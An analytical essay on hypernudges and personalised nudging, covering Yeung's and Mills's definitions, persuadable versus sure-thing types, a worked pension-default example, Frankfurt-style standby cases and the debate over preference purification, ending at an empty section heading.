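# Hypernudging and the problem of steering people toward their own preferences

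## Nudges, personalised nudges and hypernudges

A hypernudge is a system that steers people's choices by arranging how options appear to them, records what they do, and then rearranges the options in response. Satellite navigation and social media feeds are the usual examples. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word in *‘Hypernudge’*, an article published online in 2016 and in print in 2017. She built on the idea of the nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book *Nudge*.

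People who favour personalised steering hope that a system with enough data about each of us can lead us to what we ourselves want. But if the system leads people to choices they would have made anyway, it seems to add nothing, and if it leads them to different choices, its supporters need some reason to say that those choices reflect what people themselves want.

### Choice architecture and the nudge

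Choice architecture is the way options are presented to the person choosing, including their order, their wording and what happens if the person does nothing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever creates it a choice architect. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is a choice architect, and so is one who puts the cake in front without thinking about it, since the food has to go somewhere. Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, concludes that a new nudge typically replaces an older one rather than introducing influence where there was none. The useful comparison for any nudge is therefore with the person's unaided choice, meaning what they would have chosen without that nudge but still under other influences.

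Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as "any aspect of choice architecture that alters people's behaviour in a predictable way" without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, treats this as the established definition, though critics have attacked it. The definition excludes bans, taxes and subsidies. Sunstein's examples of nudges include alarm clocks, text messages about a doctor's appointment and apps that count calories.

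The standard example is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Sunstein thinks defaults may well be the most effective nudges. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, explains the reasoning using pensions. People give too much weight to the near future and so save too little, but they also dislike effort and tend to stay wherever they already are. Thaler proposed using the second tendency against the first. Under an opt-in plan, workers have to act to start saving, whereas under an opt-out plan the employer enrols everybody and workers have to act to stop. Both plans offer the same two options, but switching from opt-in to opt-out had dramatic effects on how much people saved.

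The most extreme figures for defaults come from organ donation. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a study by Johnson and Goldstein in which around 98 to 99 per cent of people became donors in several European countries where donation was the default. Most defaults have far smaller effects. The donor percentage is also easy to misread, because it includes everyone who would have opted in anyway.

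The definition does not require a nudge to be good for anyone. Thaler and Sunstein proposed using nudges to help people make choices that are better "as judged by themselves", a programme they called libertarian paternalism. But Mills and Sætra point out that a vendor who arranges a shop so that customers buy something profitable that they will not much enjoy is also nudging. Personalisation is supposed to address whether a nudge serves the person being nudged.

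### The problem of heterogeneity

A single default for a whole workforce treats very different people alike. Sunstein called this the problem of heterogeneity: a nudge that does good on average may help some people a great deal and harm others. Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* describes a study by Linda Thunström and colleagues of a nudge that made people spend less. Spendthrifts moved closer to the spending that was best for them, while tightwads, who already spent too little, moved further away. Judged only on its average effect, the nudge would have seemed a success. Mills reports a similar finding about messages that used people's attitude to the future to encourage saving. A minority took them as permission to spend more today.

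The theoretical case for personalising nudges is arithmetical. If *w*ᵢ(*o*) is how well off person *i* is with option *o*, a choice architect who must steer everybody to one option can at best achieve maxₒ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*o*). An architect who can steer each person separately can achieve Σᵢ maxₒ *w*ᵢ(*o*), which is never smaller and is larger whenever no single option is best for everybody. But the second architect has to know *w*ᵢ for each person, or guess it well. Bad guesses can easily cancel the gain, and good ones require data that cost money and intrude on people's privacy.

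Mills (2020), in *Personalized nudging*, divides personalisation into two parts. Choice personalisation fits the target option to the individual. In his example, John and Susan both want to save for retirement, but a contribution of 6 per cent of pay is too much for John and too little for Susan. The choice architect therefore nudges John toward 4 per cent and Susan toward 8. Delivery personalisation fits the method of nudging to the individual. The architect can nudge Sasha and Rory toward the same option by different methods. Sasha procrastinates, so a default will probably work; Rory cares what other people think, so a message about what most people do should work better.

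Architects often combine the two. Facebook shows more photos to people who click on photos (delivery) and picks advertisements to match their past choices (choice). The two require different data, though. Past behaviour can give an architect some idea of which options a person favours, but matching a method to a person's temperament tends to require psychological testing, and Behavioral Scientist notes that such data are harder to get and raise more ethical questions. Sometimes it is also best not to nudge a particular person at all.

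The distinction matters for the puzzle about people's own preferences because only choice personalisation involves any judgement about what is right for John as opposed to Susan. Delivery personalisation tailors the method used to move each person toward a fixed target, so a company could use it to push every customer toward the same product by exploiting their individual weaknesses. The word "personalised" could refer to either kind.

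### Yeung's hypernudge and regulation by design

Yeung came to nudges from the study of regulation, which she describes as systematic control aimed at a collective problem. Its three components are gathering information, setting standards and changing behaviour to meet them. Lawyers usually think of regulation as commands backed by penalties, but regulation by design builds the standard into the thing people use. Danaher illustrates the contrast with drunk driving. A state can set a legal alcohol limit, test drivers and punish offenders, or it can require every car to have a breath-test lock that prevents a drunk driver from starting the engine.

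A lock of that kind leaves no choice, but other designs do, and Yeung places the nudge among them. She separates automated decisions, in which a machine issues the outcome (a ticket dispenser, or a lender's program that approves a loan), from decision guidance, in which software offers suggestions and the person decides. A search engine belongs to the second group. The user is free to open any of the hundreds of thousands of pages it ranks, but in practice opens something from the first page or two of results.

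Yeung calls such guidance "hyper" because all three components of regulation run in a continuous loop. The system adjusts a person's choice environment in response to their behaviour and changes in their surroundings. It also sends data back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes, and it readjusts the environment in response to trends across all users. She calls the result "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". It also works on a scale that no physical design can match, since a single change by Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

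Regulation in the sense Yeung borrows has a publicly stated objective, whereas a feed that a company has tuned to keep people scrolling serves a private one. The loop therefore applies to commercial systems better than the rest of the theory does. Yeung also argues that hypernudges are potent based on how they work, without measuring how much they change behaviour, and a very elaborate system can still have little effect.

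### A system of nudges

Writers who adopted the term after Yeung mostly treated the hypernudge as an advanced kind of nudge. Viktorija Morozovaite, for example, called it one of the most sophisticated forms of digital nudging. Mills thinks this puts hypernudges in the wrong category. He defines them as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". On his view, a single suggestion on the screen is an ordinary nudge within such a system.

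The correction is more than tidiness about words. With a traditional nudge, a person goes along or declines, and that is the end of the matter. In the arrangement Mills describes, declining one nudge produces the next, perhaps a different one, and the sequence stops only when the person accepts the outcome or leaves the system. Each nudge in the series may be easy and cheap to avoid, as the definition demands, without its following that the series is. (Mills goes on to describe three burdens that such systems place on people: avoiding them, understanding them, and serving as their experimental subjects.)

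Mills arrives at his definition by sifting four features that the earlier literature had attached to hypernudges.

*Personalisation* does not distinguish hypernudges from other nudges. Hypernudges always personalise, by his account, but so do some simple nudges that need no machine learning.

*Real-time change* does. An employer might review a pension default once a year, whereas a hypernudge changes as quickly as the data allow.

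*Predictive capacity* differs in degree, and largely because of the speed. Every nudge rests on a prediction, usually from a trial somewhere else, that people will respond in a certain way. A system that changes constantly gets far more chances to check its predictions, and one that personalises needs them, because each person at each moment is a slightly different case. Mills writes the general form as

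p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N)

where the letters on the right stand for any number of inputs, such as the time of day, past clicks or the behaviour of similar users. The system looks for the arrangement of options that makes the outcome most probable. The outcome is whatever the designer has specified, for instance a fast arrival or a click, and the formula has no separate term for what the person wants. If the person's wishes come in at all, they come in through the designer's choice of outcome.

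*Hiddenness* is the weakest of the four as a dividing line between nudges and hypernudges, because critics were already complaining about concealment in paper-based nudges. Yeung cites the philosopher Luc Bovens, who held that nudges "work best in the dark", but several later experiments found that nudges still work when people know about them. In 2022, Mills knew of no study that had tested this for hypernudges. It is surely harder to work out why a feed shows a particular post than why the fruit is in front of the cake, as Mills accepts.

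That leaves rapid change in response to feedback, together with the predictive machinery that such change requires.

### Four test cases

Yeung uses the speed hump as an example of a static nudge. Drivers can cross it at full speed if they will put up with the jolt. It also illustrates the problem of heterogeneity, because it slows ambulances as well as commuters. Sunstein counts speed bumps as nudges too. Mills is less sure, since the discomfort and possible damage to the car may make them too hard to ignore for something that is supposed to be easy to avoid, and a sign asking drivers to slow down might fit better. Either way, the hump is not a hypernudge, because no further nudge follows in response to what the driver does. Mills makes the same point about organ donation: the transport department does not go back to a person who has opted out and ask for just the kidneys. A hump that sank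 for ambulances would be a personalised nudge, but still not a hypernudge.

**Text reminders for student aid.** American students apply for federal help with college costs through a form called the FAFSA. Lindsay Page and colleagues texted students reminders based on their progress. Students who had not begun the form got a prompt to start, those partway through got a prompt to finish, and those who had finished got a reminder about the follow-up documents. The reminders required only a texting system that school districts already had and a short script to read the status of each application. Mills says firmly that this is not hypernudging.

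However, Mills's own definition makes the reminders harder to exclude than he admits, because they change over time and respond to what the student does. He excludes them because they go out perhaps once a week and draw on one kind of data, but his one-line definition mentions neither speed nor variety of data. So the boundary is a matter of degree. It may help to add that the script never revises its rule for choosing among three messages, however many students it handles.

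**Satellite navigation.** Google Maps tells the driver to turn left. If the driver turns right, it calculates a new route from the car's new position and live traffic data, then gives another instruction. The method stays the same while the content changes. Sunstein listed GPS as a nudge in 2014, and Yeung later made it her model of a hypernudge. Under Mills's definition, both can be right, because "turn left" is a nudge and the sequence of instructions is a hypernudge.

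Navigation is also the most favourable case for steering people toward their own preferences, because the driver enters the destination. The system has to predict traffic, but not where the driver wants to go.

Users of a **social media feed** don't type in a destination. According to figures from 2015, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined which posts they saw. The ranking adapts to what each user clicks on and to what other users do, and at that time Facebook's engineers also changed the algorithm two or three times a week. Mills and Sætra count the feed as nudging because no post is off limits, since a user can always visit a friend's page directly. The feed easily meets every part of Mills's definition, but the target of the steering is inferred from behaviour that the feed has already helped to shape.

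### Software as the choice architect

No person decides which 300 posts a particular user sees. Mills and Sætra argue that in such cases the software is the choice architect, and they call it an autonomous choice architect. They reduce the role to selecting from sets to meet an objective. A human architect who sets a default selects one option from a set {A, B, C, … n}. Often the architect also selects a method, such as a default, a social norm or a change of wording, from a second set {X, Y, Z, … n}. These are the same two decisions as in choice and delivery personalisation. A computer can select the member of a set that best serves a given objective, and it can do so for each user separately, in the time an app takes to load, using more data than any team of people could read.

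The reduction leaves out the invention of new nudges, which Mills and Sætra still regarded as a human job in 2022. They also distinguish software that chooses from software that only advises. One research system they discuss could estimate that a goal-setting programme in a care home would lead 5 per cent of residents aged 68 to 79 to stop smoking for at least three months. A person would then have to set up the programme, so the system was closer to a tool. Amazon's recommendation software, by contrast, shows its selections directly to the customer.

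Their restaurant example shows how human involvement decreases. At first the owner designs a printed menu that draws attention to certain dishes. Then the restaurant moves to screens, which switch from a daytime menu to an evening one at five o'clock. Finally it sends menus to each customer's phone, and a learning algorithm uses a large store of customer data to arrange every menu to maximise long-term profit. By this stage nobody at the company can explain why two customers get different menus.

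Some philosophers see a gap in responsibility at that point, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. Mills and Sætra reply that people still have the control that matters, because they write the program, decide where to use it, set the variable it maximises, decide which parts of the choice architecture it may alter, and shape the data it learns from. This seems right, but it does more to show that somebody at the company is answerable for the system than that anybody could justify a particular menu to the customer. The choice of variable matters most in determining whose preferences a hypernudge serves. The restaurant's algorithm would serve a different end if the owner had set it to maximise how satisfied diners were the next morning.

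### Welfare and autonomy

Welfare here means how well things go for a person by that person's own standards, following Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves". Mills uses the word more loosely, for any harm or discomfort that comes from interfering with a person's will, by which he means what the person would have done without the attempt to influence them. That definition suits his purpose, which is to list the costs of hypernudges, but it would be a poor measure of their benefits. Anyone whose choice was changed by a nudge would count as having suffered an interference, including a worker who was later very glad of the pension.

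Autonomy means governing one's own choices. Yeung's demanding account takes as its model a decision that a competent, fully informed person reaches by reasoning and can explain with reasons he or she has identified and endorses. Few everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch, would meet this standard. For most purposes, a looser definition is enough, in which people choose autonomously to the extent that they act on reasons they have and would stand by.

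Welfare and autonomy do not always go together. A driver who follows every navigation instruction and gets home ten minutes early is better off without having decided much. A saver who studies the pension options carefully and then picks a poor one has chosen autonomously but will be worse off.

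## What a nudge adds when the person would have chosen the same

The suspicion that personalised steering is either pointless or misdirected rests on three premises:

1. A personalised nudge is legitimate only if it serves the person's own preferences.
2. The better a system learns those preferences, the closer its target comes to what the person would choose.
3. A nudge toward what the person would choose anyway changes nothing.

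If all three are true, every personalised nudge either changes nothing or steers the person away from their preferences. Better data would not help, because a system that learned our preferences perfectly would steer us only toward what we were going to choose anyway.

The dilemma combines claims that several writers make separately. The first premise comes from Thaler and Sunstein, who aim to make people better off by their own standards. The second is the promise of personalisation. The third is an old worry among marketers, who do not want to spend money on customers who would have bought anyway. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, comes closest to stating the whole dilemma when he asks, about people who want a nudge, "why are they not already doing what they would be nudged to do?" He was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, and he answers the question mostly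 with examples.

### Three meanings of "would choose"

The argument depends on what "would choose" means, and one of Sunstein's examples shows that it can mean at least three things. Edna is a professor whose university offers a retirement plan. She thinks signing up would be a terrific idea but has never got around to it, which embarrasses her a little. The university then switches to automatic enrolment. Edna doesn't opt out, and she is very glad to be in the plan.

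Edna's unaided choice was to stay out, at least for another year. Her considered choice, the one she would make if she were well informed and free of errors she would disown, was to join. She also endorsed joining afterwards.

If "would choose" refers to the unaided choice, the premise about idleness is true by definition, since a nudge toward that choice doesn't change it. But a system that learns Edna's preferences in this sense learns only that she will keep putting off the form, so its best prediction is that she will stay out. The dilemma holds on this reading, provided we also accept that what people do unaided is the measure of what they prefer, and Edna would reject that.

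Mills likewise describes harm as interference with what a person would otherwise have done. If this were the test of a nudge, a nudge would be harmful if it changed a choice and pointless if it didn't. Mills grants that this description is contentious, since critics could use it to call ordinary nudges harmful too.

If "would choose" refers to the considered choice, a nudge can change what a person does while moving them toward what they prefer. Edna is one case, and Sunstein gives others. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith wants to lose weight and picks lighter dishes once restaurants print calories on the menu. All three are glad of the nudge, which helps them make their considered choice by overcoming inertia for Edna, forgetfulness for Luke and a lack of information for Meredith.

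Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, warns that this reading covers two different ideas. One is a hypothetical choice, which the person would make with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. The other is a preference that the person actually acknowledges, even while acting against it. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him at once. Sugden accepts that those guests wanted the outcome of the nudge. He doesn't accept the same conclusion about people who see nothing wrong with what they are doing, and for them the charge of departing from their preferences still has some force. (How anyone could know a considered choice is a separate problem.)

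Another reading uses the choice a person endorses afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) interprets Thaler and Sunstein's test to mean that a nudge passes if the person would later assent to it, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. He adds that it matters whether we ask about the outcome or the nudge. Someone who wants to be the author of her own life, mistakes included, may be glad that she has a pension but not that her employer nudged her into it.

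On this reading, too, a nudge can change a choice without departing from the person's preferences, but this standard is almost too easy to meet. Sunstein describes Mary, who prefers a cheap health plan after her employer enrols her in it by default, but in a parallel world prefers an expensive plan because that one was the default. Mary will approve of whichever plan the choice architect picks. Requiring her approval afterwards rules out some plans, such as one she would come to hate, but it gives the architect no basis for choosing between these two.

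### With and without the nudge

Some notation helps keep these readings apart. For one person, one option and one nudge, Y(1) is 1 if the person picks the option when nudged and 0 if not. Y(0), the unaided choice, is 1 if the person picks the option without the nudge and 0 if not. The effect of the nudge on this person is Y(1) − Y(0), and there are four possible combinations of Y(1) and Y(0).

| Type | Y(0) | Y(1) | Marketers' name | Statisticians' name |
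|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option either way | 1 | 1 | sure thing | always-taker |
| Picks it only with the nudge | 0 | 1 | persuadable | complier |
| Picks it in neither case | 0 | 0 | lost cause | never-taker |
| Picks it only without the nudge | 1 | 0 | sleeping dog | defier |

*Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 paper on targeted marketing from Stochastic Solutions, includes the marketers' names for these types. A sleeping dog is someone who reacts against the nudge, such as a dissatisfied customer who cancels her contract because the company rang to ask her to renew it. The types describe a person's response to a particular nudge, so the same man may be a sure thing for a pension and a lost cause for a gym.

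Nobody can observe a person's type directly, because we never see the same person both with and without the nudge at the same moment. What an experiment can estimate is the nudge effect across a group. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the relation between that effect and the types:

P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) = P(persuadable) − P(sleeping dog)

People who would choose the option with or without the nudge ("sure things") cancel out when the two conditions are compared. The average effect can also hide people whom an intervention pushes the other way. *Counting Defiers* (2024) gives the example of a programme to help patients stop smoking, where the same experimental result fits two different groups of six. In the first group, two patients would quit either way (always-takers), two would quit only with the programme (compliers), and two would not quit either way (never-takers).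 The second group has four compliers and two patients who would quit only without the programme (defiers). In both groups, four patients would quit with the programme and two without it, but in the second the programme prevents two people from quitting.

A system that is good at predicting behaviour tends to find sure things. Stochastic Solutions describes a North American bank that mailed an offer to an untargeted tenth of its customers and saw purchases rise from about 0.9 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The bank then built a model of who was most likely to buy after a mailing, and sent the next round to the top 30 per cent. Those customers bought no more than similar customers whom the bank had left out at random. The model had picked people who were going to buy anyway. When the bank used a model that predicted the difference the mailing made, it got about three times as many extra sales as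 from mailing at random. (Stochastic Solutions altered the figures slightly to protect the bank.)

Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, report the same tendency in music recommendation at Spotify. A standard model is trained only on cases in which the user saw the recommendation, so it estimates Y(1), the outcome with the recommendation, and has no information about Y(0), the outcome without it. It favours recommending an artist to fans who already check the artist's page every week, because their behaviour is the easiest to predict. The idle side of the dilemma, where the nudge changes nothing, is therefore a practical problem that companies have commercial reasons to avoid.

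People who can be swayed by a nudge aren't necessarily making a mistake. Sunstein disagrees with the common claim, reported in *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy*, that how options are presented would never affect perfectly rational choosers. A busy diner choosing between two dishes may take the first one she sees because working out which she prefers isn't worth her time. If either would suit her, a nudge that changes her choice neither corrects an error nor leads her away from anything she wanted.

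### A pension for a thousand employees

Suppose an employer with 1,000 workers offers a pension that they must sign up for. Joining is right for 600 of them, who would do so without help. Another 250 are like Edna and want to join but keep delaying. The remaining 150 have good reason to stay out, perhaps because they are paying off an expensive loan. If the employer enrolled everybody by default, 100 of those 150 would opt out, and the other 50 would stay enrolled because they never looked at the letter.

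In the terms of the table above, 600 workers are sure things, 300 are persuadable, 100 are lost causes, and none react against the default. The employer can change nothing, enrol everybody, or set a separate default for each worker using software that predicts either unaided choices or considered choices. Suppose the software predicts perfectly and workers can always switch.

| Arrangement | Members | Choices changed | Workers who end up with their considered choice | Workers who must fill in a form |
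|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers sign up themselves | 600 | none | 750 | 600 |
| Same default for everybody | 900 | 300 | 950 | 100 |
| Default set to each worker's unaided choice | 600 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Default set to each worker's considered choice | 850 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 |

The software that predicts unaided choices is always right and changes nobody's choice. It keeps Edna out of the pension because it correctly predicts that she won't sign up. Of the three nudges, only this one is open to the objection that it does nothing. The software that predicts considered choices changes 250 outcomes, each as the worker wants, and so avoids both sides of the dilemma.

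The general default also does fairly well. It brings in the 250 who were delaying and wrongly brings in 50 others, for a net gain of 200 over leaving people alone. Perfect personalisation adds only 50 more, and imperfect personalisation can easily do worse than the general default. The 600 will join and the 100 will stay out whatever the default is, so bad predictions can affect only the other 300, who keep whatever default they get. If the software judges a fraction *a* of those 300 correctly, 700 + 300*a* workers end up with their considered choice. That exceeds the general default's 950 only if *a* is above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. Software that was right about 80 per cent of the 300 would leave the workforce worse off than a default that used no personal data.

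An employer could not learn from an experiment on joining rates which workers the nudge had helped. The experiment would show joining rise from 60 per cent to 90, but the 50 workers who drifted in would look exactly like the 250 who had been delaying, because all 300 have Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1. A model built to find persuadable people would therefore rate both groups as equally good targets. Using it would avoid nudges that change nothing, but could push people away from what they prefer. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) likewise treats a nudge as something that raises the probability of one option and lowers the others, and concludes that nobody can judge its effect on welfare without knowing the context.

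Real figures have the same limitation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study by Madrian and Shea in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new hires from 49 per cent to 86 per cent. If nobody reacted against the default, that implies 49 sure things, 37 persuadable people and 14 lost causes in every hundred. The figures don't show how many of the 37 resembled Edna. Some may have stayed in because they never considered the choice, as *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) suggests of such plans in general.

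Whether a person would have chosen the same without the nudge also depends on the period we consider. A worker who would have signed up on her own after three years counts as persuadable over the first year but as a sure thing over the first decade. The default doesn't change her final decision, but it gives her three more years of saving.

### What remains when the choice is unchanged

Even the software that predicts unaided choices does something useful in the example, because it spares 600 people a form. The premise that a nudge toward the unaided choice changes nothing is true of the option the person ends up with, but it leaves out the effort of getting there. Let *w* be the value to the person of the option chosen, and *c* the cost in time and trouble of choosing it. The benefit of a nudge is then

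[*w*(with nudge) − *w*(without)] + [*c*(without nudge) − *c*(with)]

For a sure thing, the first bracket is zero, but the second may not be. Sunstein has long stressed the burden of choosing. In *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic*, he writes that making people choose when they would rather not can impose a "hedonic or cognitive tax". *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) lists time, money, health and safety among the things that product-recommendation software could save. For something like a weekly grocery order, saved time may be most of what the customer wants from the system.

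The second bracket can also be negative. Avoiding a nudge is a burden, as Mills points out, and a hypernudge can impose it repeatedly. The 100 workers who opt out of the general default get the same outcome they would have had without it, but lose the time they spent on the form. A sure thing who gets five reminders to do what she was about to do is also worse off.

Vlontzos and colleagues put no separate value on saving the user effort. Their system recommends an item only if the user is likely to stream it after seeing the recommendation and unlikely to find it alone, because screen space is scarce and someone else could use it. A devoted fan therefore has to look up a new album herself. That seems a small loss, and measures of listener satisfaction in their trial did not change significantly. The trade-off would be different for a patient who has to search forty pages of insurance plans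 to find the one she would have picked anyway.

Another possible benefit is reassurance. A worker who has more or less decided to join the pension may feel better about it when the software recommends joining. Whether she should feel better depends on how the software arrived at its recommendation. If it predicts unaided choices, its recommendation is no evidence that joining is a good idea, because it would have recommended whatever she was leaning toward, even if that were a mistake. If it estimates considered choices, it would sometimes have recommended something other than what she was leaning toward, so a match is some evidence that she is right.

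A nudge may also change how the person comes to choose. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* separates a nudge (a feature of the surroundings that can trigger a mental shortcut) from being nudged (the shortcut is triggered) and from a nudged action (the shortcut produces what the person does). A diner who would have picked the salad after some thought may pick it because it came first. Her choice is the same with or without the nudge, so Y(1) = Y(0), but she has done less thinking. That is a small loss if she cares about choosing her lunch, and otherwise it saves her effort.

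### A nudge on standby

People sometimes value help that they turn out not to need. Suppose the employer's system waits until the last day of the enrolment period and enrols Edna, with a right to opt out, only if she hasn't sent in the form. This year, for once, she sends it in before the deadline. The system does nothing, but Edna might reasonably say she was glad to have it there.

Her situation resembles a famous example from the philosophy of free will. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. He imagines that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will intervene, by threats, hypnosis or tampering with Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide otherwise, which Black can predict from a reliable sign such as a twitch in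 Jones's face. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though which action he performs is "not up to him".

A hypernudge resembles Black more than a paper form could, because it can watch for signs of wavering and respond to them. If Frankfurt is right, a system that stays on standby does not make Edna's decision any less her own. But his reasoning also limits how much credit we can give the system. As in Frankfurt's case with Black, events that Tuesday would have gone the same way without the enrolment system. Any value it had for Edna must lie in what would have happened if she had delayed again.

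The comparison is imperfect because Edna can opt out, whereas Jones could not have escaped Black. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer reads Frankfurt's examples as separating responsibility from control, since Jones is responsible but lacks control. Edna keeps a good deal of both responsibility and control.

Most nudges, however, apply whether or not people waver. A default applies to everyone from the start, and two of Frankfurt's earlier cases are more useful for understanding it. In both, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version he panics, forgets his decision and acts purely from fear. In the other he acts on his original decision, although the threat would have been enough to move him. Frankfurt holds him responsible only in the second version.

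The same difference can arise with defaults, though they are not threats. Suppose two workers both decided last month to join the pension. One reads the enrolment letter, sees that it matches her plan and leaves it alone. The other has forgotten her plan and never opens the letter. Both would have joined without the default, so both are sure things, and the notation represents them identically. But only the first worker's membership expresses her decision, since the second's results from the default alone. So a nudge toward what a person would have chosen unaided can replace her own reasons without changing the outcome.

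The simplest way to value protection against wavering is to treat it as insurance. If *q* is the chance that Edna wavers and *L* is what she loses if she does, the protection is worth *qL*, less whatever trouble the system causes her. If each of the 600 workers who would join anyway actually had a 2 per cent chance of forgetting, the default would rescue about twelve of them. But those twelve would then be part of the nudge effect measured in an experiment. On this account, protection has value because the nudge occasionally changes an outcome, and it is worth nothing to someone who would never waver.

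The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some goods require a benefit to be secure across many possible circumstances, including very unlikely ones. If you tell me the truth only because it suits you, I have the benefit of a true statement but not the good of your honesty, which requires that you would also have told me the truth had it been inconvenient. If a pension were a good of this kind, a standby system might be valuable even to someone almost certain to sign up.

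Whether a nudge adds anything in this case depends on the kind of danger. In *Restating the claims*, Pettit distinguishes natural dangers, where we want better odds, from dangers that depend on another person's will, where we want security. We get vaccinated because it makes illness less likely. We want the law's protection even against people who are perfectly well disposed toward us, because otherwise we depend on their staying that way.

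Edna's forgetfulness looks more like a virus than like another person's power over her. Someone could reply that next month's Edna is in effect another agent, whose weakness of will threatens present Edna's plans. Pettit does include weakness of will among the dangers that other people pose. But I don't depend on my future self's goodwill in the way I depend on an employer's, and my future self may have learned something that justifies a change of plan. Pettit's argument therefore gives little support to standby nudges beyond their value as insurance.

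A user who relies on a company's software to keep her on track when she wavers is better protected against her own forgetfulness, but only for as long as the company chooses to protect her. If the company would redirect her as soon as another target became more profitable, she lacks the security that Pettit has in mind, even if it never does so. Paul Hurley, in a review of Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good*, doubts that security is enough, because a stranger whom someone had conditioned to do me favours reliably would not thereby be my friend. That objection matters less for Edna, who wants a pension and doesn't need the software to be her friend.

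Pettit's view also suggests a better test than whether the nudge changed anything, which is whether it would steer the person differently if her reasons were different. Black fails this test because he gets his way whatever Jones prefers. To pass it, a system that served Edna would have to leave her out of the pension in, for example, a year when she had an expensive loan to repay. The general default and the software that predicts considered choices both enrol the 600 workers who would join anyway. But if one of them took on such a loan and stopped reading her letters, the default would still enrol her.

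## What counts as a person's own preferences

In the pension example, the software could serve each worker's considered choice because the example specified that choice. A real employer can observe only what workers do and say, and both may depend on how the employer presents the plan. Economists disagree about whether settled preferences underlie such choices and how anyone could discover them.

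### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's test is that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein explains this in two ways that do not quite agree. He writes that "the lodestar is people's own judgments", and then, more specifically, that the lodestar is welfare and people's judgements are a good but imperfect way to tell whether a nudge increases it. The first version requires a choice architect to defer to a worker even when the architect thinks she is wrong about her own good. The second treats her judgement as evidence about her welfare, which someone with better evidence could in principle overrule. Sugden suggests treating the first version as the rule that binds choice architects and the second as the reason for it.

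A choice architect has to know which of a person's judgements to follow. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein define bad decisions by comparison with what the person would choose after careful consideration. Sugden objects that this comparison identifies a person's own judgement only if, beneath her errors, she has preferences that don't depend on how the options are presented. Without independent evidence of those preferences, the test is easy to abuse. An adviser who is sure that salad is best can treat anyone's choice of cake as an error and conclude that the person "really" prefers salad.

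### Preference purification

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden develop the objection at length in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They borrow the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An analyst who purifies preferences treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses the result to judge what is good for that person.

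Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a procedure for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers contradict one another. An analyst uses them to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and how much extra weight the patient gives to losses. The analyst then removes both distortions, and the doctor follows the corrected preferences. The procedure assumes that the patient has consistent preferences for the survey to measure, and that expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, is the right model of them.

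Purification is sometimes harmless. For example, some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and anyone would agree that a customer who pays more than she needs to has made a mistake. The analyst can identify the mistake by ranking the tariffs by price, which doesn't depend on how the customer sees them.

Most choices have no such ranking. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The wording seems a poor reason to value a mug at twice as much, but we cannot tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

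Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" who has complete and consistent preferences but is trapped in an error-prone psychological shell. Behavioural economists explain the errors in detail, but nobody explains how the inner agent came to have its preferences.

They test the idea on a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of the cream cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still not know how much enjoyment to give up for better health. If he doesn't, he still feels Joe's inclination toward the item at the front,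 and he breaks no rule of reasoning by acting on it. His choice would then depend on the display too, so the manager could not use it to decide where to put the cake. We could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, but SuperReasoner might then have to rank cake and fruit arbitrarily, and Joe would have little reason to accept that ranking as his own.

*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of purification, tries to do without the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons. This avoids the implausible psychology, but Joe could make his attitudes fit together by always choosing fruit or by always choosing cake, so coherence alone does not identify his preference.

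The critique is much stronger for Joe than for Edna, who wants to join the pension whichever way the university describes it.

### Sunstein's reply

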